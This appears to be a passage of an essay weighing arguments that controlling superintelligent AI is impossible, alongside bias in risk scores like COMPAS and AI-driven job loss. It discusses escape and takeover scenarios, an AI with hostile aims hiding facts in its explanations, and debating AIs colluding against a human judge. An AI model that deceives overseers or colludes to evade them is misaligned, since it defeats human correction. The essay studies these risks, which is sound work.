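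Controlling a system doesn't always require predicting each of its decisions. Few people can guess a strong chess program's next move, but they know it will be legal because the program considers only legal moves. They also know that the program will probably win, which is the more worrying prediction if a superintelligence has goals that people don't share. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of safe actions that they could restrict such a system to.

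Yampolskiy similarly claims that a superintelligence could not give people an explanation of its decisions that was both complete and simple enough for them to understand. This is plausible, and in a sense already true of today's language models, since a complete account of one answer would include billions of calculations. But people often rely on incomplete explanations, and they can check some results without knowing how they were found, for example with a proof checker. Explanations are still a poor safeguard on their own, because an AI with hostile aims could leave out exactly the facts that would have made people refuse.

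In the podcast argument that Koçak and colleagues reconstructed, Yampolskiy adds that a system able to modify itself can always store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last. A proof that covered only the code inside the system would be worthless, but a proof can cover every possible input, including instructions that the system reads back from outside. A program running on seL4, the formally verified microkernel, can download any code, and seL4 should still keep the program out of memory it has no permission to use. This guarantee limits what the program can reach, whatever its aims. It would be much harder to guarantee that a system will keep the same aims while it rewrites itself.

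### The demand for proof

Yampolskiy wants those who believe control is possible to prove it. This is a reasonable rule for companies that want to build a superintelligence, just as medicines regulators require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible, any more than rejecting a drug for lack of evidence shows that it is harmful.

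Proving impossibility is also a much bigger task. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky adds that humans are minds too, and some of them are nice. This is encouraging, but no human has had anything like the power of a superintelligence, and many people with far less power have abused it.

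Yampolskiy also quotes Chong, a control engineer, who describes the problem as one of "controlling controllers" and thinks it is not so different, at least in principle, from the problems in engineering textbooks. However, the controllers in those textbooks don't try to evade the engineer's control.

### Safety for all time

Much of Yampolskiy's case depends on his demand for 100% safety, a standard people don't apply to other extinction risks. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting in the next century is about one in a million. Astronomers look for such asteroids, and people don't consider their work a failure just because some risk remains.

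Yampolskiy could reply that building a superintelligence would be a choice, unlike facing asteroids. But governments also choose to keep nuclear weapons and to allow research on dangerous viruses, and critics of these policies usually object to the size of the risk relative to the benefit. People also can't use the standard to decide what to do, because no option meets it. Even if one country decides not to build a superintelligence, another may still build one.

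People could have a good chance of keeping control indefinitely without being perfectly safe in any year, if the yearly risk of losing it fell fast enough. The word "indefinitely" seems to strengthen his case because small risks add up over time. If the chance of an irrecoverable loss of control is 0.1% every year, the chance that it happens at some point in 5,000 years is over 99%. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the risk is about 1% in the first decade, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third. The total for all future time is then only about 2%, which leaves a 98% chance of keeping control forever.

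The risk may not fall like this. Yampolskiy told Daily Philosophy that AI research makes tremendous progress every six months, while safety researchers mostly find new methods that don't work. If that continues, the risk will rise. But he also quotes Gans's observation that an AI would face its own control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI. A superintelligence that believed Yampolskiy's argument would have good reason not to build a successor. It might still build one if it expected a rival to do so first, for the same reasons that companies race today.

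### Machines that make their own parts

Landry and Ellen's theory, substrate needs convergence, applies to machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without human help. A substrate is the physical material from which something is built. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short summary, living things could not survive alongside such machinery, and a safe version is "impossible in principle". *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary for general readers of one of Landry's works, makes the stronger claim that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

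Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, sets out the reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient machinery has to run its own mines and factories and make its own replacement parts. It also keeps learning new code.
2. The parts and the code vary. Some happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or get copied more often, and these become more common even if nobody planned it.
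3. The conditions that suit machines differ from those that people need. People have to stay near room temperature all their lives, for example, while chips can survive a much wider range and factories need great heat to make them.
4. A control system has to detect an effect before correcting it, and can do this for only a small share of all the machinery's effects. Selection acts on all of them.
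5. Changes that suit the machines therefore build up until people can't survive. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen compares this to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but the parasite changes the rat's behaviour. A stretch of code might similarly redirect a superintelligence that never noticed it.

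The first step is true almost by definition, but it excludes today's AI systems from the argument because they depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. The other steps are empirical and depend on how much variation the machines pass on, how strongly it affects their survival, which of its effects harm people, and how quickly a control system can respond. Ellen gives reasons for expecting the worst on each point, but doesn't calculate how the speed of the harmful changes compares with the speed of correction.

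One reader of Ellen's post objected that a superintelligence could prevent nearly all variation in its software. Selection requires variation that machines pass on. The superintelligence could have many copies of itself check one another using checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a file that almost always change if the file does. A good 256-bit checksum misses about one random change in 10⁷⁷. Even if a million billion machines each suffered one random change every second for a billion years, the chance of missing even one would be less than one in 10⁴⁵.

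Ellen replied that such methods work for simple errors, such as a flipped bit, but not for software viruses, a neural network's false beliefs or unexpected interactions between automated factories. In *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen attributes the objection to a lack of practical understanding, especially among people trained in pure mathematics or physics. Part of this reply is strong, because a checksum shows that code has changed but not whether the change is harmful, and a machine that learns is supposed to change. The AI could still keep its goals and safety rules in a part that never changes, and use checksums only for that part, but it would then have to make sure that the fixed part could keep governing everything else.

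Ellen also argues that error correction makes matters worse by removing the harmful variants it can detect and leaving the others to spread. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. The effect is real, but doctors have slowed it by combining drugs, because bacteria that resist one drug rarely resist them all.

Step 4 is also disputed. In the discussion of *What if alignment is not enough*, a summary of the theory, one participant expects a superintelligence to find control easier than people do, since building protections takes intelligence. The reply there is that this objection disputes only the size of the control problems, not their existence. But their size is crucial, and step 4 doesn't establish it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking any of the roughly 10²⁷ molecules in its air. Likewise, a control system only has to keep the conditions that matter to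 people within safe limits, which it can do without following every effect of the machinery.

Ellen answers that temperature and pressure are misleading examples because they are easy to measure, unlike innumerable other conditions. The history of CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, supports both sides. People released them for about four decades before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Nobody had to track every molecule, but a faster or less reversible effect might have done enormous damage before anyone found it.

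The longest exchange was about whether values can survive selection. A reader asked why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted eating them, even though it would be useful. Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows and people need much the same environment. Ellen added that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because even a few that ignored it could spread. The point about time is weak because Landry expects machines to destroy the ecosystem within 500 years, although Landry and Ellen argue that machines would evolve much faster than animals. The point about universal restraint is better, but it depends on the other machines not stopping the few from spreading.

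The reader who suggested checksums also thought that an aligned superintelligence could move its factories to other planets or, if it found the danger unavoidable, shut itself down. Ellen accused the reader of assuming the conclusion, since according to the theory an AI cannot stay aligned. But the theory is supposed to hold even for an AI that starts out aligned, and such an AI would have some time to understand the danger and act, unless its values changed before it noticed. Ellen also replied that nobody should risk all life on Earth on this hope, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't prove impossibility.

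The reader who asked about the cows concluded that these considerations show, at most, that the problem is unsolvable in practice. One could easily describe a simple imaginary world in which an intelligent system controls its own evolution, so whether it can do so in the real world depends on the facts. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That would be right if the evidence for practical unsolvability were strong. But the danger would then differ from ordinary problems in difficulty and stakes, not in being logically impossible to solve.

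### States and companies

Companies already undergo a kind of selection. A firm that saves money by dumping waste in a river can undercut its competitors and grow, even if its owners mean no harm. Government fines for pollution have changed which firms do well, though they have worked better in some countries than in others.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has worried that there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025) answers in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that people already exert some control over states and large companies, whose combined knowledge and power exceed any individual's. Bowkis concedes that this control is imperfect and has worked only because a few people could turn one powerful body against another. For example, states impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws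 to restrain social media companies.

When his interviewer at Daily Philosophy asked why democracy, courts and laws could not restrain AI, Yampolskiy similarly explained that these institutions work because people are roughly equal. Even so, he said, people have often had to wait for a dictator to die. He imagined an AI "a thousand IQ points smarter" than all humans combined, which would not die, would not care about courts and could not be punished.

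The figure is meaningless, because IQ scores compare people with one another and have no scale for an intelligence so far beyond them. Intelligence is also only one source of power. Chess programs play far better than any human, but anyone can close them. Still, Yampolskiy is right that a court can punish a company because the police and the banks will enforce its judgment, and the company can't defeat all of them.

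Bowkis's proposal tries to restore that balance by setting AI systems of similar ability against each other. In debate, one such method, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human decides who wins. The hope is that exposing an opponent's lie is easier than deceiving the judge. Bowkis admits that people may be unable to judge a debate between systems much more capable than themselves. The two AIs might also gain more by cooperating against the judge, as companies sometimes fix prices instead of competing.

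A deeper difference is that states and companies consist of people. A government that orders a massacre needs soldiers to carry it out, and some may refuse, desert or tell the press. A company depends on employees who can resign and customers who can go elsewhere. These people don't have to understand the whole organisation to obstruct it. An AI that ran its own factories and power stations wouldn't need their cooperation, so the comparison with states and companies is most reassuring while AI systems depend on human workers.

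*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that how hard it is to control a superintelligence depends largely on how fast AI reaches that level. Democracies took centuries to develop courts, elections and a free press, and they made terrible mistakes along the way. If AI systems became more capable over decades, people could build institutions for them and correct some of the failures. If the change took a few weeks, most parliaments could not pass a law before it was over.

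## Bias in risk scores, an ordinary problem with an impossibility theorem

One form of bias has no complete solution, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra. Yet writers who set existential risk apart often cite biased decisions as a harm that engineering and law can handle, and premise 4 of their argument depends on such examples. The best-known case of this bias is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

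### What ProPublica and Northpointe measured

Northpointe, a private company, developed COMPAS. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the program turns their answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, judges used the score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

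In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica compared defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 with what they did afterwards. It counted people as reoffending if they went to jail for a new crime within two years, and it treated both medium and high scores as high-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
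| Share labelled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share labelled low-risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those labelled high-risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to be labeled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

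Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups. The last row of the table supports this, since a high-risk label was correct about as often for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica answered that the score may look fair to judges, who are its main customers, but not to the defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but correcting it doesn't settle the dispute. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data set inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction lowers the share of high-risk labels that were right, but it has little effect on the error rates in the third and fourth rows, which were the basis of ProPublica's complaint.

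### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no score could have met both standards in Broward County. The proof uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
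- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who do not reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people labelled low-risk among those who reoffend.

As a share of the whole group, the people correctly labelled high-risk come to p × (1 − FNR), and those wrongly labelled high-risk come to (1 − p) × FPR. Among everybody with a high-risk label, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so the wrong labels equal the correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. This gives

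(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ as well. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the score labels 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 are 70% of all high-risk labels, so another 150 people are labeled wrongly, which is 30% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In a group with a base rate of 20%, the score labels 140 of the 200 who reoffend high-risk and wrongly labels 60 of the other 800, or 7.5%. A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to get one in the first group.

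The formula also shows that Northpointe could have done little about the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If a high-risk label had been as reliable for white defendants as for Black ones, and had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%. The Black rate was 45%, so 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups would have remained.

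Northpointe could have equalised the error rates instead, but a high-risk label would then have meant a different chance of reoffending for each group. If both groups had the overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37%, about 67% of Black defendants labelled high-risk would reoffend, compared with 56% of white ones. A judge who treated everyone with that label alike would then be harsher on white defendants than their risk justified.

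### A theorem about every score

COMPAS labels come from a cut-off, but a score can also state a probability, such as a 30% chance of reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for such scores:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% do reoffend.
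- Among people who reoffend, the average score is the same in both groups.
- Among people who do not reoffend, the average score is the same in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, with x and y each the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the overall average score is py + (1 − p)x, and calibration means that this equals p. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the rearrangement would divide by zero. The prediction is then perfect, because everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

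Neither exception, equal base rates or perfect prediction, helps a court much. If base rates are equal, giving every defendant the same score meets all three conditions but doesn't help a judge tell defendants apart, though more informative scores may also meet them. No one can predict crime perfectly. In ProPublica's analysis, COMPAS correctly ranked the risk of about 64% of randomly chosen pairs of defendants, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

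This result is in some ways stronger than the theorems about superintelligence. The halting theorem shows that every checker fails on at least one program, which might be a program nobody would ever run. In contrast, every imperfect risk score violates at least one of the three conditions wherever base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the score, so it applies to a human judge who estimates risks without a computer.

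Better prediction reduces the harm. With a positive predictive value of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05, the false positive rates in the example fall from 30% and 7.5% to 5% and 1.25%. One group's rate is still four times the other's, but far fewer people in either group are harmed by a wrong label.

### How institutions live with the result

Given the theorems, people have to choose which kind of fairness matters most, and the choice depends on what the score is for. Chouldechova calculates the effect of giving a harsher penalty to people labeled high-risk. If the label adds 100 days in jail, the 21-point gap in false positive rates means that Black defendants who would not reoffend spend about 21 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not. Equal false positive rates therefore seem very important when the penalty is jail.

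Errors in risk scores matter less if a high score leads to help. US federal courts have a score intended to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, and some people it labels high-risk may get counselling they didn't need. Most people would think that a much smaller injustice than an unnecessary month in a cell. So a court can do a good deal to reduce the harm by changing what follows from a high score, without changing the score itself.

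Institutions also accept some disparity and add safeguards. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to treat them as decisive. It also required a written warning about the scores' limitations, including the concern about racial bias. Defendants can still appeal to have individual mistakes corrected, though appeals don't equalise the error rates.

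A government can also stop using a program. The British Home Office did this in 2020 with one that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged it in court. Officials then have to make the decisions themselves, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to them too. Dropping a score is still sensible if the score is badly designed or officials trust it too much, but doing so can't remove the conflict between the measures.

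In the long run, even the base rates can change. ProPublica's data recorded arrests, not crimes, so if police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from the police. Großmann cites Ensign and colleagues (2018) on how such differences can grow. Police who patrol an area more heavily observe more crime there, and software that learns from those observations sends even more patrols. Better records would remove the false part of the difference, and programmes that help people avoid reoffending could reduce the real part. Both take years but are possible in principle.

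### What the law requires

Anti-discrimination law does not require the combination that the theorems rule out. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people differently because of race or sex. It also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, but allows such a rule if the employer can justify it. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is legal only if the business needs it.

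As a rule of thumb, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has long looked more closely when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference. The law also limits the remedies. Since 1991, it has barred employers from setting different pass marks for different races on a job test, though doing so would be the most direct way to equalise error rates.

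The American rules have weakened considerably in 2026. In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A person who challenges the practice must prove that it caused the unequal outcome and offer an equally effective alternative that produces fewer unequal outcomes.

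The Justice Department's conclusion about the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines is not a court ruling, does not change the law, and binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Federal agencies have nevertheless retreated from disparate impact. The Education Department dropped its own standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

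The European Union has gone further on paper. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Other systems that assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk, as do many used in employment, education and credit. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible, and look for and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must reduce the remaining risk to a level they can judge acceptable, but they do not have to eliminate it.

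Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools and risk scores, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their developers change them significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

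One part of the amendment should make bias easier to find. Comparing error rates by race requires data on people's race, which European privacy law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. More companies may now use sensitive data for this purpose, but only where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

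So premise 4 is right that law can deal with much of the harm from bias, but whether it does depends on politics. A Black job applicant in the United States has less protection from federal agencies at the end of 2026 than at the start, for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

### Bias in language models

The theorems cover only part of what people mean by bias. A fair system should treat two CVs alike if they differ only in the applicant's name, and the theorems do not rule this out. Researchers can measure this bias directly by changing the name and seeing whether the decision changes.

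In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave CVs to language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which applicants should get an interview. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model to avoid bias was enough to prevent it. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so attempts to remove one bias may have produced the opposite one.

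The two researchers then took models whose internals they could change, found the patterns of activity that represented race and sex, and neutralised them. This usually cut the difference to less than one percentage point, and it never exceeded 2.5. The models remained about as good at other tasks. This is an impressive result for a problem that many people consider deeply rooted in training data, but most employers do not have the access to a model's internals that the method requires.

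Other tests show that bias can be hidden. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test in which people pair words quickly. They asked eight models, all trained to reflect human values, to match names or groups with words such as "home" and "work". The models looked fair on standard benchmarks, but their pairings showed widespread bias across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. These associations also went with biased choices when a model had to compare two people.

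Companies have also reported progress. In October 2025 OpenAI tested political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and found 30% less of it in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. That rate is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics, and it would still allow up to 100,000 such answers in a billion. Developers have since replaced all the models in these three studies, so the figures are better evidence that people can measure and reduce bias than of how much remains.

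Even here, somebody has to decide what counts as bias. Großmann gives the example of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who edited a program's representations of words in 2016. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would agree with both decisions, but neither could be derived from the data.

### Two standards for "unsolvable"

An impossibility theorem does not by itself set a problem apart from ordinary ones. If the test is whether a solution exists even in principle, as in premise 5, then bias in risk scores counts among the supposedly special risks, and so does a group's choice of a restaurant or a government whenever Arrow's theorem applies.

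A defender of the argument could object that nobody needs a score that is fair in every sense at once, and that a court that makes few mistakes and corrects most of them has solved the problem well enough. That seems right to me about courts. But if an acceptable result is enough for bias, it is enough for AI control too, and none of the theorems about checking programs or networks rules out an acceptable result.

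The better reply is that errors in risk scores are limited and people can correct them. In ProPublica's data, 1,154 Black and white defendants were labeled high-risk and did not reoffend. Some may have spent weeks in jail because of the label, and nobody can give them that time back. But a court can release them, the county can compensate them, and officials can study the records and change the cut-off for future defendants. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make such corrections or benefit from them.

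This reply is strong, but it changes the test from whether a problem is solvable to whether its failures are reversible. It also shows why an impossibility result could matter more for superintelligence than for COMPAS. Appeals, compensation and gradual improvement all require people to survive the error and still be in charge afterwards. So does Großmann's advice to treat AI safety as a continuing task, with constant monitoring and adjustment. Declining to use the system is the only one of the institutional responses to the fairness theorems that doesn't depend on recovering from a mistake.

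## Job displacement, and whether it stays an ordinary problem

Job losses should be easier to remedy than biased risk scores. No theorem rules out a solution, and a government can pay the people who lose their jobs, retrain them or help them move. But governments have often failed to use these remedies, which also depend on employers still needing people for some work.

### Lasting losses from Chinese imports

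The best-studied recent case is the surge of Chinese goods into the United States. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 2000 to 2019. The surge levelled off in 2010, but nine years later the zones with many factories competing with Chinese imports still had lower employment and incomes than the zones with few.

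Import competition cut manufacturing employment by 1.54 percentage points of the working-age population, 55% of the total fall. Most of the people affected did not find other work nearby or move away, so about 86% of the loss showed up as lower overall employment. In a town with 10,000 working-age adults, that would mean about 154 fewer factory jobs and 132 fewer people in work. Hanson told Planet Money that economists had expected a country that creates and destroys millions of jobs a year to absorb a couple of million factory workers. Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern where coal mining had declined since the 1980s, so the slow recovery was not unique to trade.

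Americans also gained from cheaper goods. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that even on a generous estimate of these savings, 82 commuting zones with 6.3% of the population ended up with lower real incomes, while the rest of the country did not. The economist Nicholas Kaldor had pointed out in 1939 that a government can tax the winners from freer trade and compensate the losers, leaving nobody worse off. So a remedy existed in principle, and the United States had a programme meant to provide it.

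### A remedy that reached few people

*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, and longer for those in training. In the first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications. Congress later loosened the rules, and officials approved 81% of applications in 1980, but under President Reagan the rate fell below 15%. Between 2004 and 2006, when Chinese imports were rising fast, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Autor and colleagues estimate that the imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

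The main studies disagree about whether the program helped the people it did reach. Mathematica, a research company, worked on a nine-year official evaluation that compared participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years the participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time they spent in training. The evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. They cautioned that four years might be too short to see the benefits of training, and that the Great Recession fell within the period.

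Benjamin Hyman found the opposite in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, using 20 years of earnings records. Some of the officials who decided applications were much more lenient than others, and which official a group of workers got was largely luck, so Hyman could compare workers who differed mainly in which official they got. Those who got in and retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 during the training. I find this design more convincing, because people who choose to join a programme may differ from those who don't in ways that no comparison group captures. But it measures the effect only on workers whose approval depended on the official.

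Wage insurance, a smaller part of the programme, also did well. It paid workers over 50 up to $10,000 of the gap between their old wage and a lower new one. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above the age limit with those just below it, and found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. It also brought the government more revenue than it cost.

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from randomised trials. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four, with 6,465 participants. The programmes trained people for sectors with strong demand for staff, such as health care and information technology. They also screened applicants, taught general work skills and helped with job placement. In the year after training, participants earned 14% to 38% more than people whom a lottery had kept out. In the three trials with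 longer follow-ups, the gain in the latest year measured was 12% after about six years, 34% after five and 15% after eleven. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs and only slightly from higher employment.

These results are unusually good for job training, but one site, which trained people to clean up environmental hazards, had little effect on earnings. The programmes accepted only applicants who passed tests of motivation and basic skills, and most participants were low-paid workers without degrees, so the results may not apply to a 50-year-old accountant. Some participants may also have taken jobs that other people would have got. A French experiment with job-search help found a good deal of this where jobs were scarce, but not where they were plentiful.

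So premise 4 of the argument, that harms like lost jobs have solutions, is true in the sense that some remedies work for the people who get them. That would have been little comfort to most people who lost factory jobs in 2004. As in the comparison with bias, the argument also applies a stricter standard to AI control than to job loss.

### The position in late 2026

AI has not yet caused job losses on the scale of those from Chinese imports. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off well over a million people a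 month.

The count is only a rough guide. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count misses companies that stop hiring but lay nobody off. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but few laid-off graphic designers can quickly become electricians.

Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment in call centres, where jobs are exposed to AI, was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove they caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI can do much of that work too, so some of them may have to move again. The Philippine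 industry association, however, says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

Wage insurance suits people who find a new job at lower pay. But the world's largest such scheme, in the United States, covered only older workers who had lost their jobs to trade.

### If employers no longer need people

Retraining and wage insurance both depend on workers finding another job. The training trials worked by moving people into sectors that were short of staff. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, no sector would be short of staff, and there would be no new wage for the insurance to top up. People would have to live on what they owned or on what the state gave them.

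Companies could automate more than is good for them. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, but the worker has less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. With ten equal firms, each bears only about a tenth of the lost sales it causes, so all of them automate more than would be best for them as a group. Giving workers a share of the profits reduces the excess automation but eliminates it only under an extreme assumption about where the money is spent. Pollution has the same structure, since a factory bears only part of the damage it does, and the textbook remedy is a tax.

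A tax requires a government that wants to levy it and spend the money on its people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may stop wanting to do either.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep them in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also do the work without which these systems would stop.
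3. If AI does the work instead, the second kind of influence disappears and the first becomes weaker.
4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, such as making products addictive, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to change laws and public opinion, which lets them replace still more people.
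6. People end up unable to command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

Job displacement could weaken people's influence over the state even if no AI seeks power and each one does exactly what its company or government department asks. A state depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials, so it can't easily ignore them. If it drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing and paperwork, a general strike would barely affect it.

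*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that live on oil. It proposes taxing tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, and passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. The paper claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose citizens receive a lot from the state but have little say in how it is run. Correcting this makes the comparison more useful, because it shows that people can be prosperous without having political power. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before finding it and remains a democracy. This supports the paper's advice to act early.

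Losing power can be an existential catastrophe even if people remain prosperous, since the term covers more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly requires that people have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and, permanently, every realistic means of regaining it. Mass unemployment alone would not meet this condition, nor would a few decades of bad government that people could still end.

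### Ownership, taxes and votes

People who earn no wages may still have income from what they own. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, people will own the companies and machines by default, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and a government could tax anything above that.

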